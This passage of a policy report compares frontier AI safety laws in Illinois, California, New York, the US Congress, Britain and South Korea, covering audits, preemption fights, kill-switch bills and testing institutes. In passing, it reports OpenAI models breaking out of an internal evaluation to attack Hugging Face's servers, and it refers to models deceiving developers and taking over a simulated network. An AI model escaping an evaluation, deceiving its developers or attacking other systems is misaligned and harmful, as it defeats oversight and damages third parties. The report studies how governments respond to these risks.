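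The Illinois rules address several familiar weaknesses of private auditing. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with people who know frontier model safety, and must get access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

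The Illinois rule is weaker in one respect than California's SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general see the full audit report. Illinois officials can ask for the report, but the company may leave its redactions in.

The audit is also a check on compliance rather than a test of the model. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could follow it, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The EU's Code instead requires outside evaluation of the model's risks, with some exceptions. The two requirements would complement each other, because evaluating a model is of little use if the company ignores the result.

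Two companies have recently gone further than American law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that first proposed safety frameworks, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

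OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators who stay inside a company may notice problems that an annual visit would miss. But they are less independent than bank examiners. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and no American statute obliges them to continue the arrangement. These agreements are soft law, as safety frameworks were in 2023. Legislators made frameworks compulsory after the leading companies had adopted them, and they may do the same with embedded evaluators.

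Illinois's revival of the audit requirement is also relevant to Benhabib's condition that people who lose an argument can reopen it. Supporters of the audit lost in California and New York but won in Illinois, where the vote in one chamber was unanimous. Any large developer that wants to operate in Illinois will need the audit and must publish the results, so people in California and New York will also be able to read them.

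### How SB 53 can change

SB 53 provides three ways to keep the law current with new technology and with rules made elsewhere. The first is an annual review by California's Department of Technology, which must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and hear from academics, industry and developers of open-source software. It should also prefer definitions that let a company know before training whether the law will apply, and that an outsider can verify.

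The department can only advise, so changing a definition takes a new act of the legislature. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold itself each year, with an expert board's approval. That would have been faster, but officials could have extended the law to more companies without a legislative vote.

The second is the content of the frameworks, in which each large developer must explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If an international body improves its standard for testing models, companies in California have to address the new version when they next review their frameworks, which they must do at least once a year. The duty is light, since a company may explain that it has adopted very little.

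The third is deference to federal rules on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting rules by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and doing so. If it makes that declaration but falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law.

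Federal guidance is not normally binding, but this clause could make it a legal duty for any company that opts in. New York has a similar clause but requires copies of the reports. In Illinois, a designated federal rule can replace the whole Act, but only if it also requires independent audits of comparable strength. Congress could still preempt all three laws entirely.

### An alleged breach

New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, so any enforcement before 2027 must come from California. *Fortune* reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developers'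 intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

Both sides accepted that OpenAI had to follow its framework but disagreed about what a sentence in it meant. Settling such a dispute would normally clarify the norm, but under SB 53 only the attorney general can take the question to court, so the Midas Project can't sue. A company also benefits from writing its framework loosely, because a breach is then harder to prove. From 2028, Illinois will require an auditor to give a written opinion each year on whether a company has substantially complied, and to explain any material deviation.

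## The United States federal government and the state laws

While California, New York and Illinois were writing their frontier safety laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop them. Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption, but it has not yet done so for AI safety. Since the spring of 2026 the Trump administration has moved towards some of the norms it had resisted, and the main bills in Congress are based heavily on the state laws they would replace.

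### Attempts to halt state legislation

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the federal budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, but let them keep laws that helped the industry. Supporters cut the moratorium to five years to seek a compromise. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill contained almost no federal rules to replace the state ones.

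The administration then tried to act without Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. In December President Trump signed an executive order, which can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. According to the Associated Press, the order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". It also directed the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws, and threatened to withhold broadband funds and other grants from states with such laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations. According to CSIS, these called for a light-touch national framework that would preempt existing and future state laws.

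The task force does not appear to have sued over any frontier safety law. The latest firm evidence is from June 2026, when the Associated Press reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against any state AI law or withheld any money.

Informal pressure had more effect. In Utah, a bill modelled on the New York and California laws stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The speaker of Florida's House held back the governor's AI bill, saying Trump wanted the federal government to be in charge. Both states have Republican legislatures. Elsewhere the order deterred few people, and state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, told the news agency that her state was "pretty independent".

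### Mythos and the change in federal policy

Soon after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would allow models with serious security implications to reach the public only once "proven safe". According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials also considered a licensing system like the one for new medicines.

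The order that Trump signed in June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary programme in which companies can give the government access to their models before release. The National Security Agency leads the evaluation of the models' hacking abilities. Around the same time, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

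On 12 June, less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and invoked export control law to bar foreigners from using Mythos and Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic had released to the public. Bullock writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. He takes no position on whether the danger justified the ban. He objects that officials were unprepared, improvised with powers meant for other purposes, and gave the company no hearing.

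There is good evidence that Mythos caused much of this change. Hassett spoke within weeks of the announcement, about the kind of model Anthropic had described. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to back a federal bill. But the administration adopted only part of the norm. Its order and agreements concern testing before release and don't require any company to publish or follow a safety framework, so Americans still depend on state law for those duties.

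### The bills in Congress

Trahan worked on the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock describes it as a true compromise that everyone hates.

Some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from California's SB 53, and its deadlines for reporting incidents are the same. Under the three state laws, developers need not report many near misses, but the draft's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. However, the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer. Licensed outside auditors would assess every six months whether a large developer's precautions were adequate, which goes beyond Illinois's check on compliance.

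In exchange, states would be unable for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, this would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. The office said the three frontier safety laws would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it's hard to predict how broadly judges would read it.

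On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the core safety provisions. It adds an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois, and filings and fees like New York's. The largest developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge continuously whether their precautions were good enough. To meet the benchmark, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

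The bill would displace less state law than the June draft would have. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the clause is meant to cover laws already passed, despite the word "new". States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

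That same day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to remain able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Its closest state precedent is California's vetoed SB 1047, which had a similar shutdown duty and cost threshold. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 had concluded that the shutdown requirement had lost support, because none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included one. The Kill Switch Act has no general preemption clause and would override state law only by exempting what companies tell the government from state open-records laws.

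In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office justified the bill by citing the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face and the awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The bill fits neither case well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) allows an emergency order only after an incident, and excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation, so the company could argue that the bill didn't apply, though an attack on another company's servers is hardly a controlled test. The government acted against Anthropic because of what its models could do, but the bill doesn't count a dangerous ability alone as an incident. The attack gave the bill publicity but can't have prompted it, because the draft is dated 13 July, the week before OpenAI disclosed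 the attack.

The Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. This power is close to the release bans that governors rejected in California and New York. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

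| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue; over $500 million for the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations; for the main duties, also over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Systems needing over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Developers of the most capable models |
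| Who could stop a model | A court, if an attorney general sought an injunction | The Secretary of Commerce, for up to 90 days at a time | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | The federal government, before release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaching an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million for breaching an emergency order | Not public |
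| State law displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Transparency, auditing and incident reporting rules for catastrophic risk | Open-records laws only | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public |

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, later proposed a kill switch that companies themselves would control. In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported two Democratic proposals published on the same day. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, issued a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House member circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

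### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They take control in January, when all pending bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Congress is unlikely to pass an AI law before then. Kennedy said in September that an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the weeks after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

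The new Democratic majority still needs Trump's signature to pass a law, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and it is far short of that. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to favour light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

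Another broad moratorium now looks very unlikely, because Democrats control what comes to a vote. Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. The most plausible federal law would therefore combine real duties for developers with narrow preemption, roughly as the FRONTIER Act does. The three state laws stand until the two parties agree on a federal law.

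### The case for preemption

Developers train a model once and sell it nationwide, so the strictest large state can set the rule for everyone. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, will affect developers everywhere, although voters in the other 49 states never chose it. Congress is the only legislature that represents voters in every state. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors argue for a single standard instead of a "patchwork" of state rules.

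They have a weaker case if they mean that state duties conflict. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, for example, but a company that meets the shortest meets them all. The frameworks the three states require are nearly identical. Complying with three similar laws is a small burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though fifty different laws might be a serious one.

The best argument concerns national security and expertise. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a severe threat within a few years, only the federal government will have the staff, money and legal authority to deal with it. He says it should start building that capacity now because it can't do so in a few days when a crisis comes. He gives the Illinois audit requirement as an example of the states' weakness. Companies will pay their own auditors, who will have a reason to compete by being lenient, and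 the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. In California, Bullock says, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and the state can't realistically demand a better one, though federal officials could if they had the power to set minimum standards.

This is a strong case for a federal law, but it doesn't show that Congress has to remove the state laws. Federal officials could build expertise while California kept enforcing SB 53. The main reason to include preemption is to win Republican votes, and Bullock would accept a limited version that he calls one-to-one preemption. States would give up their rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He opposes the June draft because its clause would preempt much more than that.

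### The case against preemption

CSIS describes the states as laboratories that show federal legislators what can and can't pass. The federal bills are good evidence for this. If the moratorium had become law in July 2025, it would have come two months before California's governor signed SB 53 and a year before Illinois's governor signed that state's audit requirement. Obernolte and Trahan could still have worked from the Seoul commitments, but they would have had no American statute to copy. The states differ less than the word "laboratories" suggests, since California, New York and Illinois all use the same compute threshold and much of the same wording. But Illinois legislators restored an idea that the other two states had dropped, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors took it up within weeks.

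A federal law could also lock in the standard too early. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current "floor" on state AI legislation into a federal "ceiling". Within seven weeks of that draft, its sponsors had already added a power to suspend dangerous models.

One clause of the FRONTIER Act makes this problem worse by letting a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, which would cover fewer developers. The bill's summary mentions no power to lower them. If more efficient training made models below 10²⁶ operations dangerous, Congress would probably have to pass another law, and the states might be barred from filling the gap in the meantime. The Kill Switch Act is better on this point because officials would update its definitions every year and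 could widen them.

Preemption also relies heavily on one government's willingness to enforce the law. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides a safeguard by still allowing state attorneys general to sue developers. But at least in its section on independent assessment, a state's case stops if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, and it can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without deciding it. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and settle it.

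### Disputes over scope and over the norm itself

If the norm is that the law should require frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, the moratorium attacked the norm's validity, although it looked like an argument about which level of government should regulate. No federal law contained the duty, so no American law would have enforced it until the moratorium ended or Congress acted. Some politicians have been more direct. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump calling the danger a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". He rejects a legal duty but seems content for companies to keep their voluntary promises.

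Most of the others in the debate disagree about scope and form. Cantwell wants a stronger federal standard with independent testing. Thune is negotiating a duty of care. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Hawley wants a firmer process than the administration's informal one. Thom Tillis, another Republican, disagreed with Trump's "hoax" remark and said the industry should write rules first, after which Congress could "codify some of them". That would delay the legal norm, but safety frameworks became law in California in roughly the same way. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, attacked the June draft but accepts narrow, conditional preemption in its own proposals, so it too objects to the scope of the clause.

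The White House recommendations of March 2026 are harder to classify because the effect of preempting the state laws depends on the rest of the federal bill. If Congress included similar duties in the bill, the norm would survive and might be stronger. If it imposed duties only on other subjects, such as child safety, the effect on frontier developers would be the same as the moratorium's.

Although the word "hoax" implies a simpler position, Trump accepts that the state may control an AI developer but rejects a standing public rule for when it does so. He wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and his administration had used such power against Anthropic in June. His rejection of a standing rule matters if Lesch and colleagues are right about the effect of fair hearings. The FRONTIER Act would let a company demand a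 quick hearing at which the government had to justify its order, and would bar federal officials from restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk outside the Act's process.

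## Britain and South Korea, hosts of the first two summits

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the next one, in Seoul, with South Korea, so both governments helped shape the norms. South Korea's National Assembly passed an AI statute in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The British government promised a law in July 2024 but has still not introduced one. Yet Britain has an institute that tests many of the most capable models before release, while the safety duties in South Korea's statute covered no models when they took effect.

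### Britain's promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, repeated the promise on 17 July but did not name a bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the following year. He planned to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute, then a team inside his department, into a more independent body. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a law, says the government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy published in January 2025.

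The reasons for delay changed. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which would take at least another year. Ministers were fighting the House of Lords over copyright at the time, so adding it to the bill tied a rule for a few AI developers to a dispute involving musicians and publishers across the country.

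A month later, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. In *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That works when a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, but a health regulator cannot examine a frontier model before its release.

The 2026 King's Speech contained no frontier AI bill either. In May, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs that the government was relying on the institute, a growing industry of private AI assurance firms, and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In July he told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the approach (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

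Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and disbanded the science and technology department. This led peers to ask what had become of its AI plans (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Burnham also gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table as minister for AI. By October the government wanted to lead the world on frontier safety but could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

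### The cyber bill and the latest refusal

Britain's nearest thing to frontier AI legislation is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 12 October ministers said they were considering changes to the bill to cover loss of control over AI systems and the reporting of near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). They tabled the amendment a week later, and the detail will follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

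In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Elle Smith (2026) describes the new clause as very broad. If an energy company relied on an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems or make it run the tests, and penalise it if it refused. Smith objects that ministers added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving roughly one day for scrutiny.

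That is a fair complaint, especially because Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it. The clause is also an odd way to approach frontier safety, because it depends on who uses a model, whereas the Seoul commitments depend on what the model can do. A developer that uses a dangerous model only internally supplies no hospital or power station, so the clause as Smith describes it would probably not apply.

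On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a general AI law. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not be legally required, because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports his view that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players but no rules.

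His claim that no country could pass such a law alone is wrong if taken literally, since California did. His argument is stronger for countries where few frontier developers are based. California can regulate companies with offices and staff there, and few companies would give up the EU market. Britain accounts for about 3% of the world economy, and it hosts Google DeepMind but not its American parent company. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It can, but stricter terms make a company more likely to sell its newest model elsewhere first.

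The available figures suggest that AI laws delay or prevent some model releases, but not many. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. Even if the EU's AI Act caused the entire difference, it would have affected only 4% of releases. A few delays could still matter a great deal if they involved the models best at finding software flaws, which British defenders need as soon as attackers have them.

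### The legal position of the AI Security Institute

The institute grew out of a government taskforce in 2023. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said its research would inform policy and provide technical tools for regulation. Ministers thus expected the institute to support rules that others would make.

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech announcing the change, he said its staff did not study freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias, but worked on severe dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. In a written statement published by UK Parliament, he said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. The change suited an American administration that disliked AI regulation and was suspicious of work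 on bias, though it also left the institute's focus closer to the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. No statute establishes the institute, so it has little legal protection, and a minister could abolish it almost as easily as Kyle renamed it.

With companies' agreement, the institute tests models before release, tries to defeat their safeguards, and tells the developers what it finds. It had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to the minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). It has over 100 technical specialists, far more than the EU AI Office's evaluation unit. In 2026 its testers found that OpenAI's newest models could take over a hardened simulated company network.

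The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, disclose an incident, or delay a release that its testers consider unsafe. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps of this kind. Britain has no agreed definition of acceptable risk, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a deployment. The committee also finds that Britain's controls on models used internally and its protection for whistleblowers are too weak. California's SB 53 at least partly addresses incident reporting, internal use and whistleblower protection.

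In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He said that early child labour laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with just four inspectors. He wanted to show that institutions matter as well as laws, and he is right. But the 1833 act also gave the inspectors the right to enter mills and question the people in them. The institute has no right of entry, although it has many more experts than the inspectorate had.

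### Access as a reason not to legislate

The institute's good voluntary access to companies' models has weakened the political case for a law. When Narayan raised the possibility of legislation in July 2026, he noted in the same evidence that companies already gave the institute their recent frontier models before release, eWeek reports. An MP who wants compulsory testing has to explain why Parliament should require what companies already do.

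Officials also fear that the institute could lose early access to American models even if the regulator were a new, separate body, according to a *Guardian* report cited by Constantin. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had proposed a compromise, a narrow frontier safety bill that built on the companies' voluntary commitments but kept the government's institute out of enforcement so that companies would keep trusting it. The officials' fear undermines that compromise. ControlAI wants the government's institute itself to become the regulator. If the officials are right, companies may object to either arrangement.

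However, the same facts make a strong case for a law. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the labs and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They would hardly have needed to if access were secure. A company can withdraw access after an unwelcome report, and the US government can apparently influence it too. An institute that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests also has a reason to avoid upsetting them, however honest its staff are.

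A British law could fix only part of this. Parliament could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it could not force a company in San Francisco to share a model it did not plan to sell there. It could more easily require incident reports and published safety frameworks from companies that do business in the country. Those duties would add little burden for companies, since most of the large ones already have similar duties in California or Europe. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory testing than against the rest of the norm.

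### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets duties for the operator of an AI system whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. The operator must:

- identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life;
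- set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents;
- submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The Act left the threshold to an enforcement decree, a set of rules that the government can change without a vote in the National Assembly. The decree set it at 10²⁶ operations and added two conditions: the system must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A model has to meet all three requirements. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad did.

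Korean models are well below the compute threshold. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean models of early 2026, uses about 33 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold. Some foreign models have probably crossed it since, based on Epoch AI's tracking, but the ministry would still have to decide whether they met the other two conditions.

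The Act applies to activity abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to handle the safety submissions. At least in the text of the law, these rules deal with the problem of foreign developers that Reynolds considers so difficult.

Enforcement is much weaker. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. If a company breaches the safety duties, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry has also suspended investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases such as deaths or grave violations of rights, to give companies time to prepare. Rules like these give a foreign developer little reason to leave Korea, so the continued presence of the big American companies in that market does little to rebut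 Reynolds.

The National Assembly first amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. The changes strengthened the national AI committee and supported research, public purchases of AI and access for disadvantaged groups, but did not tighten the safety duties. One legislator had proposed delaying the Act's regulatory provisions by three years, so the grace period was a compromise of sorts.

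### What the Korean legislators borrowed

The Act's safety duties overlap with the Seoul commitments on risk assessment, mitigation and preparation for incidents. But the Act does not include the more distinctive commitments, which are to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and hold back a model that the developer cannot make safe. Developers submit the results of their safety work to the ministry, so the public may never see them. Naver published a safety framework in June 2024 under its Seoul commitment, and the Act would not stop it from withdrawing the document.

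The Korean statute's overall design is closer to the EU's. Like the AI Act, it combines a compute threshold for the largest systems with stricter duties for AI used in sensitive fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The threshold is the American figure. It is harder to tell whether legislators took Article 32 from the Seoul commitments or the AI Act, because the two were finalized within weeks of each other, while the Korean bills were still in committee.

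Much of the rest came from Korean industrial policy. The Act commits the government to supporting data centres, training data, start-ups and AI clusters. Legislators had been working on AI promotion bills since 2020, and the final text merged nineteen of them. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, including Naver's and SK Telecom's, to compete to build a national foundation model. A low threshold would have imposed regulatory costs on companies that the state was paying to catch up with American companies.

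In Acharya's terms, this is localisation. Korean legislators took a foreign idea about severe risk and fitted it into a programme for national growth, in a form that threatened no Korean company. As in his Southeast Asian cases, a fairly small group adapted the idea. Few Koreans were paying attention to AI when the Assembly passed the bill by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. Civil society groups complained that the Act gave little protection to people harmed by AI systems.

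Japan, which led the G7's work on the Hiroshima code, passed a statute without penalties, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. The Act created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Companies must try to cooperate with the government's measures, and officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give advice. The Act sets no compute threshold and does not require companies to write a safety framework. A company that ignored official advice would risk its reputation and its relations with the ministries, which can matter much more to a Japanese firm than to an American one.

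### Why only South Korea legislated

Votes in parliament do not explain the difference. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in 2024 and could have passed almost any bill it introduced. South Korea's parties agreed on the AI Basic Act even while they were fighting over the presidency. Britain probably lost time when Kyle left the technology post in September 2025 and when Burnham broke up the department the following summer, but the bill had already stalled under Kyle.

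Dependence on the United States explains more of the British case. Ministers reportedly delayed the bill in 2025 to stay in step with Washington, and in 2026 Reynolds publicly cited the fear of losing American models. Yet South Korea also depends on the United States, for defence as well as trade. In November 2025 it promised Washington that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies, but it kept the AI Basic Act.

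Timing partly explains why South Korea passed a law and Britain did not. The Korean Assembly voted less than four weeks before Trump returned to office, when the American government still supported the Seoul commitments. Keeping the Act after that required no new confrontation with Washington, and its high threshold and grace period made it easy to tolerate. The British bill had no published text when American policy changed, so ministers could shelve it without repealing anything. If they had introduced it in the autumn of 2024, they might well have passed a weak version.

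South Korea's domestic AI industry also helped, because it gave legislators a reason to pass a large AI statute full of subsidies and support, to which they could easily add some safety duties. A British frontier bill would only have imposed obligations, mostly on foreign companies. When Kyle widened the bill to make it more than a burden on a few developers, he extended it to copyright, an issue on which British AI companies and artists bitterly disagreed.

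Timing and the contents of the bills therefore seem the best explanation, and American pressure seems to be the main reason the British bill has not returned. The Korean outcome fits this explanation because legislators there adopted the norm in its least demanding form. That outcome would be stronger evidence if South Korea enforced the duties in its law against a large American developer and kept them despite objections from Washington.

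### A dormant statute and a working institute

If adoption means that the law requires something of developers, South Korea has gone further than Britain. Its safety duties are in a statute, and officials could apply them more widely by lowering the threshold in the decree. They may not need to, because developers keep using more computation and their models will cross the existing threshold. The Act also gives Korea's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024, the legal basis that Britain's lacks. British campaigners can cite only a broken promise, whereas Korean campaigners can ask the ministry why it is not applying Article 32.

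Britain has so far had much more effect on models than South Korea. Its testers have examined dozens of frontier models and reported weaknesses to the people who could fix them. In practice, Britain has gone beyond what companies promised at Seoul about outside checks. The Korean Act does not require outside testing.

The British government also still accepts the voluntary norm. In October, in remarks published by the Cabinet Office, Narayan told companies that they should "not release the system" if they could not control the risks. That is close to the strictest of the Seoul commitments. Reynolds objects to making any of this a legal duty. If the objection means that Britain must always wait for other countries, Reynolds is contesting the validity of the legal norm in Britain.

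A Korean government could leave its law unused for years, but would have to repeal it publicly to remove it. Britain could quickly lose access to a main developer's models because the developer could legally stop sharing them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants domestic legislation and an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can advance during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention would partly address Reynolds's worry about acting alone, but only if the United States joined.

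## China's safety frameworks

China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and many of the risks discussed there now appear in official Chinese documents. The Communist Party controls who sits in the legislature and who runs the ministries, so citizens can't vote out the people who write the rules. Even so, Chinese officials and experts have revised their main AI safety document twice, while the EU's Code of Practice is still in its first version.

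### Binding rules and advice

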